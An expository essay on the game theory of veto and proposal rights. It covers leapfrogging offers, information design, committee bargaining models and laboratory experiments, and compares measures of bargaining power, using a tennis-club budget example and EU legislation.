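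He may be able to escape by making a low offer first, which Ali and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. Suppose the chair's ideal is either 30 or 55, and the treasurer opens with slightly less than 10. A chair at 30 signs, since that is better for her than nothing. A chair at 55 refuses, because she would rather wait for 100, which is slightly closer to her ideal. He learns from her refusal that her ideal is 55. He then offers 100 and has no reason to lower it, because the only chair who would have refused 100 has already signed. He averages about 73, as he did with the menu.

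A seller can't do this, because every buyer likes a low price, so the eager ones would take it too. It works on the chair because she can find a share too high as well as too low.

Ali and colleagues prove more generally that there is an equilibrium in which a patient proposer gets nearly everything he could have got by committing to a plan in advance. They assume that both sides are equally patient, that the proposer's best menu would be an unbroken range ending at his ideal, that the vetoer never wants more than he does, and that her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal.

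Both results can hold for the same people with the same rights and the same secret. Whether the chair keeps the benefit of her privacy or the treasurer takes it back depends on which pattern they both expect, and Ali and colleagues attribute this to norms. In some cases, an unfavorable norm leaves the proposer worse off than if he could make only one offer. This dependence on norms seriously limits the theory as a guide to who controls a decision, because one cannot tell the norm from the formal rules. The ambiguity disappears in cases like the one in the table, where ideals near the default are the most likely. Full delegation is then the most the proposer could get even with commitment, and a patient proposer gets about that much in every equilibrium.

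### Choosing what the vetoer learns

All these models assume that the vetoer knows her own ideal. Often she doesn't, and the proposer commissions the study or presents the case. Oregon's voters misjudged the default because they overlooked state aid, but a voter can also misjudge how much school spending would be good for her. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) examine a proposer who can decide what the vetoer learns about her own ideal.

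Suppose the treasurer wants to raise the club's annual fee by $100. Neither he nor the chair knows what change would suit her best, and her ideal is equally likely to be anything from a $100 cut to a $100 rise. If she refuses his proposal, the fee stays the same. If her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual change and her ideal, she accepts a rise of up to twice her expected ideal. Her expected ideal is zero, so she refuses any rise.

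If she learned her exact ideal privately from a study, the treasurer's best proposal would be a rise of $67, which she would sign if her ideal turned out to be a rise of more than $33. The chance of that is one in three. He can double it by giving her less information, with a study that shows only whether her ideal is above or below a cut of $33. Two times in three it is above, and her expected ideal is then a rise of $33, so she signs the same $67 rise.

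In half of the cases in which she signs, her true ideal is below $33, and she would have refused if she had known. Her consent is informed and rational given the evidence she has, and the study contains nothing false. Yet on average she gains nothing over the default, because the treasurer asks for the most she will accept given her improved estimate.

Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy is always either a single yes-or-no answer of this kind or no information at all. For example, if the chair's ideal could be no lower than a cut of $20, the treasurer should commission no study. Her expected ideal is then a rise of $40, so she will sign a rise of $80. The result is the same whether or not the treasurer sees the answer before he writes his proposal.

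These results depend on strong assumptions. The treasurer must be able to commit to the design of the study and to an honest report of its findings. If he already knew the chair's ideal and could only tell her what it was, she would have no reason to believe him, because he wants a higher fee whatever her ideal is. He must also dislike risk or be neutral toward it. The results also depend on how the chair's dissatisfaction grows as the fee moves away from her ideal. If it grows in proportion to the distance, her average ideal no longer determines her answer, and the treasurer may want to provide some information even if he is sure that she favors a rise.

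### Proving part of the truth

A vetoer who knows her own ideal may have documents that prove something about it. When the proposer always wants more, the vetoer never gets a better offer by fully disclosing her ideal. In the original example, a chair who proves her ideal receives an offer that is no better for her than the default.

Partial disclosure can leave some chairs better off. Suppose there are ten equally likely chairs with slightly different ideals, three close to 30 and seven close to 50. If none discloses anything, the treasurer offers about 100 and no chair gains. But suppose the three near 30 and four of those near 50 can each prove that they belong to this group of seven. Within the group, the chance of an ideal near 50 is 57 percent, which is too low to justify risking an offer of about 100, so the treasurer offers about 60. The four chairs near 50 gain about 40 points each.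 The remaining three can't join the group because their documents would not support the claim. The treasurer's average also rises, from about 70 to about 72.

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) compare voluntary disclosure by the vetoer with disclosure by an outsider who knows her ideal and has committed to a rule for what to reveal to the proposer. They show that for any average payoffs such a rule could give the two sides, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to them. The vetoer therefore needs no trusted intermediary. The theorem requires that no single ideal be very likely, which is why the example needs ten chairs instead of two. It also assumes that she can prove any true statement about her ideal, even that it lies in some irregular set of possibilities, and real documents rarely allow this.

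The theorem covers bad outcomes for the vetoer as well as good ones. When the chair's ideal is equally likely to be 30 or 50 and she cannot prove which, the treasurer offers 60. Once she can prove it, the treasurer may take silence as a sign that her ideal is 50 and offer 100 to any chair who says nothing. A chair at 50 is then 40 points worse off whether she speaks or not. Ali and colleagues point out that the option to disclose can leave the informed party worse off than if disclosure had been impossible.

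A chair who cannot prove anything is safe from that inference only while the treasurer has no other way to find out what she wants. He could study the budgets she has signed before or ask her friends. If a vetoer uses a brain-computer interface, the proposer might draw on recordings of the vetoer's brain activity.

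## Repeated decisions

So far, the treasurer has written every draft of the tennis club's budget, and the chair's signature has settled it. In many organizations, several people get a turn to propose, and a new budget follows each year, often with the previous year's as the default, as under Oregon's safety net. With these two changes, the same veto can give its holder almost no control over the budget or almost complete control.

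### Taking turns to propose

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of shared proposal rights in 1989. Suppose the three members of the club's committee, Ana, Ben and Carla, have $100 to divide among three teams. Each captains one of the teams and wants as much as possible for it. They draw lots for who proposes, and a proposal passes if two of the three vote for it. If it fails, they draw lots again, but a dollar agreed one round later is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1. The game ends when a proposal passes, and if none ever does, nobody gets anything.

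*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory work, notes that patient members of a large enough committee could sustain any division at all if they rewarded and punished each other for past behavior. Modelers therefore usually assume that members treat every round alike, whatever happened before.

Under that assumption, each of the three captains expects a third of the money at the start of any round, because they are all in the same position. If δ is 0.9, refusing a proposal is worth 0.9 times $33.33, or $30. If Ana draws the lot, she needs one more vote, so she offers $30 to Ben or Carla, keeps $70 and leaves the other captain with nothing. In a committee of *n* members where *q* votes pass a proposal, the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)δ/*n* of the money, and each of the *q* − 1 partners gets δ/*n*.

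If the club required unanimity, Ana would have to pay each of the other two captains $30 and would keep $40. All three would hold a veto, but before the draw each would still expect a third of the money. Giving everyone a veto protects the captains who lose the draw at the winner's expense, and over many draws these effects cancel out.

In the laboratory, proposers get more than anyone else, but less than the formula predicts. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer found this in 2003 with committees of five, even after people had played many times. Talking brings the results closer to the theory. When Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees message each other before a proposal, the non-proposers competed for a place in the majority by naming the low share they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least. Under unanimity, the proposer cannot leave anyone out,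 so members don't have to compete. They mostly talked about fairness, and the divisions became more equal.

Evidence from real governments is less favorable to the formula. By the formula, the prime minister's party should get a disproportionate share of cabinet posts if it is the proposer. Critics of the model find that the division of posts is closer to proportional to the votes each party contributes, as Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005) note in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*.

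### Choosing who proposes how often

The captains expect equal shares because the lottery is fair. In *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (2004; published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2006), Kalandrakis asked what happens if someone can rig it. He defined a member's power as the share of the money the member can expect before anyone knows who will propose. He proved that a suitable lottery can produce any division of power, however patient the members are, under any voting rule in which adding supporters never turns a winning proposal into a losing one.

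In his most striking example, Carla's vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. She is also more patient than Ana and Ben, with a δ of 3/4 against 1/4 for each of them. Even so, there is a lottery under which Carla expects 1/9 of the money and Ana and Ben expect 4/9 each.

If Carla expects 1/9, refusing a proposal is worth 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12 to her. So Ana and Ben will offer her 1/12 when they propose and keep 11/12, while Carla takes everything when she proposes. If her chance of proposing is π, her expected share is π + (1 − π)/12. Setting this equal to 1/9 gives π = 1/33, which leaves Ana and Ben a chance of 16/33 each. As a check, Ana and Ben each expect 16/33 × 11/12 = 4/9. The working paper prints the chances as 1/36 and 35/72, but these do not solve its equations. The error is small and does not affect the theorem.

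Carla accepts so little because she can expect little from waiting. If she refuses, Ana or Ben will almost certainly make the next proposal and offer her the same amount, which will by then be worth a quarter less to her.

The general proof works the same way. Kalandrakis starts from the division he wants to produce and works out the share each member would need in return for a vote if members expected that division. He then has every proposer win over the set of members who can pass the proposal for the smallest total share. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some lottery over these proposals gives, on average, the division he started from.

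But the lottery may have to be extreme, especially when Carla loses little by waiting. With a δ of 3/4 and a fair lottery, she would expect two thirds of the money. If her δ were 0.99, a 1/33 chance of proposing would be enough to give her about three quarters of it, and holding her to 1/9 would mean letting her propose about once in 800 rounds. The theorem shows what a designer of the rules could do in principle, but few real committees give the only member who can approve proposals so small a part in drafting them.

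Kalandrakis anticipates the objection that the people with the most votes usually make the most proposals too. He answers that rules can separate voting rights from proposal rights, and cites the European Union, where small and large countries took equal turns in the presidency of the Council of Ministers although their votes had different weights. Custom can also separate them, as at a rowdy student assembly where everyone has one vote but the loud and eloquent speakers make most of the proposals.

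He argues that the choice of lottery can undo any advantage the voting rule gives, but the choice of voting rule cannot always undo an advantage the lottery gives. If two people have equal chances of proposing and delay leaves them somewhat worse off, no voting rule gives one of them everything. In his account, votes still matter, because changing the voting rule while keeping the same lottery changes what people expect to get.

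### What a veto adds

In *Voting And Vetoing* (1994), Eyal Winter studied committees in which some members have a veto and found that the members without one earn nothing in equilibrium. In a 1996 article, he showed that their share shrinks toward zero as members lose less from delay.

To see how this fits with Kalandrakis's theorem, suppose a proposal now needs Carla's vote and one other. The table gives the percentage of the money she can expect with this veto and without it, when any two votes are enough. Ana and Ben are equally likely to propose.

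| Carla's chance of proposing | Delay costs 50%, no veto | Delay costs 50%, veto | Delay costs 5%, no veto | Delay costs 5%, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 14 | 14 | 33 | 54 |
| 1 in 3 | 33 | 43 | 33 | 84 |
| Always | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a fair lottery, Carla's veto adds 10 points when delay costs half the money and 51 when delay costs 5 percent. When delay costs little, Carla can refuse a poor offer and wait for her turn to propose. Ana and Ben can't do the same to her, because if one refuses, she can turn to the other.

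The veto adds nothing in the first and last rows. If Carla never proposes, she has no turn to wait for, so she accepts almost nothing. If she always proposes, the others have no turn to wait for, and she gets everything even without a veto. In the second row, the veto is also worthless when delay costs half the money. Carla then accepts such a small share that Ana and Ben would seek her vote anyway, so requiring it changes nothing.

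McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, built a more general model of this interaction and warned that ignoring it leads to mistaken conclusions about what each right does. In the second row, for example, one veto is worthless and the other adds 21 points, although the rules on voting and proposing are identical. In McCarty's model, vetoes also differ in how many votes it takes to override them. According to anonymous student notes on the article, Wikisum's *McCarty*, he argues that proposers work around the partners who would require the largest concessions. A strong veto that can be overridden can therefore leave its holder out of the winning majority, because the others concede less by overriding it than by winning the holder's support.

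The same notes list time horizons among the factors that determine a veto's value. A president in the last months of a term can't wait long for a better bill. Winter examined setting a deadline on negotiations and adding members without a veto as ways to limit vetoers. In the example with a fair lottery and a 5 percent cost of delay, Carla expects 84 percent of the money if talks can go on indefinitely. With only two rounds, she expects 44 percent. With only one, she expects 33 percent, because any proposer can then leave the others with nothing.

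Experiments support part of this. In *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010), groups of three, some with a vetoer, divided money. In Sung's earlier dissertation (*Dissertation abstract*, 2007), the sum shrank by 5 or 50 percent after each failed proposal. Vetoers who got to propose took significantly more than other proposers did, whether or not the other proposers' groups had a vetoer, but less than the theory predicts. Members without a veto were more willing to accept a small share when delay was expensive.

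The theory also predicts that every first proposal passes, but some did not. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, groups with a vetoer took longer to agree, especially when delay reduced payoffs only slightly, mostly because the other members could not get their proposals passed right away. In effect, the vetoers were holding out for better offers.

In an additional treatment that separated the two rights, the veto proved stronger. This is consistent with Kalandrakis's theorem, which concerns cases where the lottery that picks the proposer can be made as unequal as one likes. Sung still thought it was better to intervene on the right to propose, and suggested that keeping vetoers from chairing committees would do much to curb their power. The table supports this advice. When delay causes a 5 percent loss, reducing Carla's chance of proposing from one in three to one in ten lowers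 her share from 84 to 54, even though her veto is unchanged.

### When this year's budget is next year's default

In all these games, the committee divides the money once, and everyone gets nothing while there is no agreement. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari 2021) changes both assumptions. The captains have $100 to divide every year. They draw lots to choose who proposes, and a proposal passes if Carla and one other captain vote for it. If it fails, last year's division applies again.

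Suppose Carla's team got $40 last year, Ana's got $60 and Ben's got nothing. Everyone values next year's money at 75 percent of this year's. Carla wins the draw and proposes $70 for herself, $30 for Ben and nothing for Ana, and Ben votes yes.

Carla must pay Ben as much as $30, even though he had nothing, because accepting her proposal reduces what he can gain later. Until now, he could have taken Ana's $60 whenever he got to propose. Carla will never vote to give back what she has gained, so once she holds $70, only $30 is left each year for Ana and Ben. At this degree of patience, having nothing while Ana holds $60 is worth exactly as much to Ben as having $30 while Ana holds nothing, so he would refuse anything less than $30.

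If Ana wins the next draw, she needs Carla's vote, so she leaves Carla's $70 alone and takes Ben's $30. When Carla's turn comes again, she offers Ben $15 and keeps $85. Each of Carla's proposals halves the combined share of the other two, and none of their proposals raises it again. In general, the poorer of the two demands a fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of what the richer one holds, and Carla takes the rest. The table shows Carla's share after each of her proposals, starting from the same division.

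| Value of next year's money (δ) | Start | After one proposal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 85 | 96 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 70 | 85 | 93 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 61 |

Members who care only about this year give everything away at once. More patient members demand more for their votes, which slows the growth of Carla's share, but in this equilibrium it still gets arbitrarily close to 100 if the committee lasts long enough.

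Carla sometimes votes to reduce her own share. Suppose last year's division was $40 for her, $40 for Ana and $20 for Ben, again with a δ of 0.75. Ana can propose $70 for herself, $30 for Carla and nothing for Ben, and Carla will agree because Ben's support will then cost her less when her turn to propose comes. Under the old division, she would have had to give him $50, leaving $50 for herself. Once he has nothing, she can win his support with $35 and keep $65. Anyone who saw only the first vote would think that the vetoer had given way.

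The veto matters here mainly because it preserves what Carla gains by proposing, since nobody can undo those gains without her vote. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, the same game with no vetoer has an equilibrium in which each year's proposer eventually takes the whole sum and loses it when somebody else wins the draw.

### A vetoer who never proposes

Nunnari then changes the lottery that picks the proposer. If Carla's chance of proposing falls, she proposes less often and also has to pay more each time, because Ben is likelier to get a turn. Suppose Carla starts with $40, Ana with $60 and Ben with nothing. In a fair lottery, Carla passes $90 after three of her proposals, which takes nine years on average. If her chance of proposing is one in ten, she needs four proposals, which takes an average of 40 years.

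If the captain never proposes, she stays at $40 forever. Her veto fully protects that share but can't increase it, because Ana and Ben take turns seizing the other $60 and neither has any reason to offer her more. The long-run outcome therefore differs sharply between a vetoer who never proposes and one who proposes very rarely, though a captain would hardly notice the difference if she expected her first turn to be a century away.

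This theorem and Kalandrakis's are compatible because a refusal has a different result in each game. In Kalandrakis's game, Carla gets only another round of the same lottery, for money that has lost value, so she will accept nearly any offer if she almost never proposes. In Nunnari's game, she gets last year's share again. A designer who wants to keep the vetoer poor can do so in Kalandrakis's game by adjusting the lottery. In Nunnari's, the designer also has to set a low starting share and ensure that she never proposes.

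The effect of patience also depends on whether the decision is repeated. When the committee divides the money only once, patience favors the vetoer, because she loses little by waiting for her turn. When each division becomes the next default, patience slows her down, because the other members consider the future losses that every concession will bring. Knowing only that Carla has a veto and that her colleagues are patient is therefore not enough to tell whether their patience helps or hurts her.

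Nunnari shows that, with a fair lottery and δ below 0.6, no division can last forever except the one that gives the vetoer everything. When δ is above 0.68, there are also equilibria in which some divisions that give everyone a share are stable, so his proof that the vetoer takes everything does not cover every equilibrium. He excludes these equilibria by requiring that a small change in last year's division have only a small effect on what people expect, and that proposers choose consistently among the divisions open to them. Both requirements are reasonable, but real committees need not meet them.

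### Sixty tokens a round

To test the theory, Nunnari recruited 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, between November 2012 and February 2013. They played in groups of three, each with one vetoer, and divided 60 tokens worth $2 in each round. The first default was chosen at random. All three members wrote a proposal, and the group voted between the default and one of the proposals, which the computer chose at random. A die roll determined whether the game continued, with a probability of either one half or three quarters. This probability stands in for patience, since people care more about the future when another round is likely. Nunnari observed 320 groups with a probability of one half and 160 with a probability of three quarters.

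The vetoers' average share rose from round to round in both conditions, and it rose faster in the less patient groups, where the future mattered less. Once a vetoer had at least 40 of the 60 tokens, they still had at least 40 after the next vote 97 or 98 percent of the time. Vetoers had at least 40 tokens in 43 percent of all outcomes in the less patient groups and 36 percent in the more patient ones. In experiments on the same kind of game with no vetoer and no communication, one person almost never took nearly everything.

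The amounts vetoers gave for votes also moved as predicted. When a vetoer's proposal passed, the partner who voted for it gained 9.0 tokens over the default in the patient groups and 5.8 in the others, while the vetoer gained 7.7 and 12.8. The other members' proposals fit the theory less well. In theory, they should never offer a vetoer more than the default, yet those that passed gave the vetoer an extra 3.9 tokens in the patient groups and 6.8 in the others. Their proposals as a whole gave the vetoer slightly less than the default, so vetoers seem to have often refused the less generous ones. As in the experiments of Kagel and his colleagues, vetoers apparently expected something in return for their consent, and part of their rise came from other members' proposals.

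These games were also short, averaging two rounds in one condition and four in the other, so they are better evidence of the direction of change than of where it ends. Every member had an equal chance of proposing in all the sessions, so the games do not test the prediction about a vetoer who never proposes, which matters most for distinguishing the right to propose from the right to block.

The theory is least accurate about equal divisions. Under the theory, the group should abandon any division that gives all three members a good share as soon as someone makes a proposal. Such divisions survived the next vote 80 percent of the time in the patient groups and 55 percent of the time in the less patient ones. Divisions that favored the two members without a veto also lasted longer in the patient groups.

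Fairness may explain some of this, but patient people can also have a selfish reason to protect each other. If Ana and Ben each hold $30, Ben might refuse to help Carla take Ana's share, because he would then face Carla alone. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, show that when the two are patient and start with large shares, this protection can keep the vetoer from taking everything, even in the long run. They consider only equilibria that no group of members could profitably agree to abandon together.

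Sethi and Verriest report that their version fits the existing experiments better than earlier models. It also implies that the vetoer can sometimes get a larger share by letting the other two players have some of her turns to propose. Those two cooperate because each needs the other's protection against her, and that cooperation can break down if they propose more often.

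## How to measure who influenced the outcome

When the three captains divide $100, each one's expected share measures how well they do, but not how much they influence the division. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) illustrates the difference with two people and a cake. Nine times in ten, chance gives the first person the whole cake. Otherwise, the second person proposes a split, which the first can only accept or refuse. Refusal leaves both with nothing, so the second person keeps everything. On average the first person gets 90 percent of the cake, but they would get just as much if they wanted to give it all away.

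### The leader's little brother

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished success from power in 1980. *Success* is how close the outcome is to what a person wants. It comes partly from the person's power and partly from luck, such as having allies who happen to want the same thing. *Influence*, the kind of power at issue here, is how much the outcome would change if the person's wishes changed.

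*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2003) describes a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, and a majority has to agree. The boys' tastes vary independently from day to day, and the leader gets closer to what he wants than the others do. Then his little brother joins the group without any say in the choice. He often likes what his elder brother likes, so on average the afternoons suit him better than they suit the boys who vote. He is more successful than they are, even though he has no influence.

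### Counting decisive votes

The oldest measures of power depend only on the voting rule. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 measured how often a member's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted yes or no at random. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik imagined members joining a coalition one at a time in random order. Their index is the fraction of orders in which a given member turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

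In the tennis club, a budget needs approval from both the treasurer and the chair. Each one's vote is decisive when the other votes yes, which is half the time, and each votes second, completing the approval, in half of the possible voting orders. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices therefore both give each of them one half. These scores would be the same if the two swapped roles or if the default were different.

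The omission is larger when there are several vetoers. In *The Strategic Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2002) consider a European Commission that drafts a law and five governments that must all accept it. Each of the six gets an index value of one sixth, so the governments together appear five times as powerful as the Commission, even though only the Commission can write the proposal and the governments can't change it.

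In *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, Widgrén and Napel (2002) give an example in which a large shareholder needs the support of one of two smaller ones. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the large shareholder two thirds of the power and the others one sixth each. But if the large shareholder can make one of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split the gains, the recipient has to accept almost nothing, because the two small shareholders can't decide anything without the large one. They point out that the result changes when the parties disagree about policy instead of dividing a prize. A voter whose approval is needed can then limit how far the proposer moves the outcome, as the chair does when the default is 30.

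Garrett and Tsebelis called for a moratorium on index studies of the European Union because of these omissions. Napel and Widgrén disagreed, arguing that someone choosing fair voting weights for a council of countries should ignore what each government currently wants. Their defense works for that task but doesn't help with the tennis club, where the two votes have equal weight and the dispute is about the right to write the budget.

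### Average distance from the outcome

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed a measure in 1999 that does take account of who proposes. They model the procedure as a game and work out its outcome for every combination of ideal points and default. They then calculate Δ*ᵢ*, the average distance between the outcome and party *i*'s ideal. For comparison, they imagine an onlooker who has no part in the decision but whose ideal varies over the same range, at an average distance of Δ*d*. Their *strategic power index* is

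Ψ*ᵢ* = 1 − Δ*ᵢ*/Δ*d*

A party that always gets exactly what it wants scores 1, and one that does no better than the onlooker scores 0.

Suppose the treasurer's ideal, the chair's ideal and the default are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of one another. If the treasurer makes the only offer, the outcome is on average 12.5 points from his ideal, 20.8 from the chair's and 30.8 from the onlooker's. The index is 0.59 for the treasurer and 0.32 for the chair, so it captures the advantage of proposing, which the older indices do not.

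The proposer's advantage comes from choosing the proposal. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover proved that if the proposals in a simple vote are random, the new index equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg replied that real proposals are not random, because a proposer chooses them with the other parties' responses in mind.

Napel and Widgrén raise a more damaging objection, which is that distance from the outcome measures success, and averaging it over many cases gives average success. The index rates the little brother, who has no vote, as more powerful than the boys who vote. In the club, a member who had no say but always agreed with the treasurer would score 0.59, the same as the treasurer.

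Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answer that averaging over all combinations of preferences removes luck. They assume that the parties' ideals are independent, and regard cases like the little brother's as outside the framework. If the ideals are independent, nobody without a say can be systematically lucky. But allies tend to agree, so an observer who applied the index to their actual preferences would mistake agreement for power. Steunenberg and Schmidtchen later suggested giving each party its own onlooker, and Napel and Widgrén accept that this would solve some of the problems. For example, if the little brother's onlooker shared his tastes, the brother would score zero.

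The index is most useful to someone who has to choose a role before knowing what they will want. A person who could become either treasurer or chair would reasonably prefer the role that leaves them 12.5 points from their ideal to the one that leaves them 20.8 points away. The index is less useful for explaining why this year's budget came out at 70.

### Small changes in what a party wants

To answer that kind of question, Napel and Widgrén compare the actual outcome with a *shadow outcome*, the one that would have occurred if a single party had been different. If *x* is the outcome and *λᵢ* is party *i*'s ideal, their measure is

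*Dᵢ* = ∂*x*/∂*λᵢ*

This is the number of points by which the outcome moves for each point that the party's ideal moves, while everything else stays the same. With the treasurer at 80 and the chair at 50, the outcome formula for a single offer gives these values:

| Default | Outcome | Treasurer's influence | Chair's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 to 50 | 100 minus the default | 0 | 2 |
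| 50 to 80 | The default | 0 | 0 |
| Above 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

If the default were 10, a treasurer who wanted 79 would get 79. If the default were 30 and the chair's ideal rose from 50 to 51, the highest share she would sign would rise from 70 to 72, and the treasurer would propose 72.

The chair has all the influence at 30, yet she ends up no better off than if she had refused, whether her ideal is 50 or 51. The outcome changes with her ideal only because the treasurer uses it to work out how much he can take.

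When the default is between 50 and 80, the two are deadlocked and neither has any influence by this measure. The outcome moves one for one with the default. If the default is last year's share, the people who settled last year's budget are the ones with influence over this year's.

Napel and Widgrén also allow for a change in what a party does, rather than in what it wants. At a default of 10, the chair could refuse the treasurer's proposal of 80 and lower the share by 70 points, but she would be 10 points worse off. She therefore has a large effect on the outcome if she acts against her own interest, but none if her wishes change slightly and she still acts on them. Saying that the chair "could have stopped it" is a claim about her actions, while saying that the budget "reflects her views" is a claim about her wishes.

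To compare roles before anyone's preferences are known, Napel and Widgrén average the measure over many cases. In their example, a proposer makes a single offer to five voters and needs four of them to accept it. The default is 0, and everyone's ideal outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A small shift in the proposer's ideal moves the outcome by 0.625 times as much on average, compared with 0.15 times for a shift in any one voter's ideal. A particular voter constrains the proposer in only 7.5 percent of cases, but in those cases the outcome moves twice as far as the voter's ideal.

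If the five voters act together and the one with the second-lowest ideal speaks for them, their combined figure is 0.75, higher than the proposer's. So the same calculation can rank either the proposer or the vetoers first, depending on whether we count the vetoers individually or as a group.

### Exchanging one party's wishes for another's

A small change in someone's wishes can fail to reveal influence that a larger change would reveal. Görlach and Motz give an example in which the proposer's ideal is 1, the vetoer's is 2 and the default is 2.5. Refusing would leave the vetoer 0.5 from her ideal, so she accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and the proposer offers 1.5. If his ideal moved to 1.1, he would still offer 1.5, but if hers moved to 2.1, he would have to offer 1.7. The sensitivity measure is therefore 0 for him and 2 for her.

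But suppose the proposer wanted 2, as the vetoer does. He would then offer 2, and the outcome would move from 1.5 to 2. If he were a dictator, the same change of mind would move it from 1 to 2, so by this comparison he has half of a dictator's influence. If the vetoer wanted 1 instead, the outcome would move from 1.5 to 1, while a dictator's change of mind would move it from 2 to 1. She therefore also has half of a dictator's influence.

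Görlach and Motz derive their measure from four axioms. A dictator has power 1, and a party whose wishes never matter has power 0. If chance decides which of several games the parties play, a party's power is the average of its power in each, as long as full agreement between the parties would give each of them the same payoff in every game. Finally, two parties with equal *gains* each have power one half. A party's gain places its actual payoff on a scale from 0, the payoff it would get if the other party had full control, to 1, the payoff it would get if it had full control itself.

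They prove that for two parties only one formula satisfies all four axioms. If *g* is a party's own gain and *h* is the other party's, its power is

*ρ* = ½(*g* + 1 − *h*)

A party therefore gets credit for what it gains and for what it makes the other party give up.

For three or more parties, they could show that an extended formula satisfies the axioms, but not that it was the only one. In a revised version, Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, replace the equal-gains axiom and obtain a unique formula for any number of parties. They give one party the wishes of each of the others in turn and calculate how much worse the resulting outcome would be by that party's original preferences. They divide each loss by what it would be if the party were a dictator, then take the average. In the example above and in the tennis club, both versions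 give the same numbers:

| Default | Outcome | Small change: treasurer | Small change: chair | Exchanged wishes: treasurer | Exchanged wishes: chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a default of 30, the two measures give different answers about who has more influence. A slight change in the treasurer's wishes has no effect, but if he agreed completely with the chair, the share would fall from 70 to 50. At a default of 60, a slight change in either party's wishes has no effect, but complete agreement would end the deadlock.

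In the club, the new measure doesn't make the distinction that Barry wanted. There are only two parties, and together they can choose any share, so giving one of them the other's wishes always leads to full agreement. The treasurer's score is then the fraction of the way the outcome has moved from the chair's ideal to his own. At a default of 30, the outcome of 70 is two thirds of the way from 50 to 80, so he scores two thirds. This measures his success relative to the chair. The measure does make Barry's distinction when chance settles part of the outcome, as with the cake, or when there are more than two people, and it would give the little brother a score of zero.

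With three parties, the measure can be negative. In one of Görlach and Motz's examples, three people with ideals of 0, 0.5 and 1 choose a point on a line. The first makes an offer to the second. If the second refuses, the second and third bargain patiently and settle at 0.75, halfway between their ideals. The second would accept 0.25 to avoid that, so the first offers 0.25. If the third person's ideal were 0.5, the second could wait for 0.5, and the first would have to offer it. Because the third person wants 1, the second accepts a deal with the first that moves the outcome from 0.5 to 0.25, further from what the third wants, and the third's score is −0.25.

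The following table compares the averages when the treasurer's ideal, the chair's ideal and the default are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The last column is for a member who has no say but always agrees with the treasurer. The rows use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Measure | Treasurer | Chair | Member with no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik or Penrose-Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
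| Average distance | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Small change in wishes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Exchanged wishes | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

On average, all three measures that account for the procedure rank the proposer above a single vetoer. For a particular budget, the choice between the last two depends on which change a member wants to test. The sensitivity measure shows whether a slightly thriftier chair would have produced a different budget. Testing whether it matters that the chair isn't a friend of the treasurer's requires swapping the wishes of the two.

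Görlach and Motz also use their measure to compare the right to propose with gatekeeping. A committee faces a legislature of three members who decide by majority, and each participant's ideal outcome and the default are random. If the committee can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it scores 0.64 and each legislator scores 0.11. If it can only choose whether to release a bill, which the legislators can then rewrite, the committee and each legislator score 0.24. If it has to release a bill that the legislators can rewrite, it scores zero. Tripling the number of legislators hardly changes the committee's scores.

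### European laws from 2009 to 2019

Applying such a measure to a real legislature requires knowing how the outcome would have changed if one party had wanted something else, which nobody can observe. Görlach and Motz estimated it for the European Union with a model fitted to 1,016 legislative proposals from the decade after 2009. All of them followed the ordinary legislative procedure, the successor to codecision. This procedure allows up to three readings and still requires the Parliament and the Council to agree on the final text. The Commission can withdraw its draft during the first reading, and the Council still needs unanimity to accept amendments that the Commission opposes.

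In the first half of the period, the Parliament amended 89 percent of the drafts at first reading. The Council accepted 98 percent of the amended texts when the Commission supported all the amendments, and 14 percent when it didn't. About one proposal in seven failed. Formal rejection occurred only seven times in ten years, because most failed proposals stalled.

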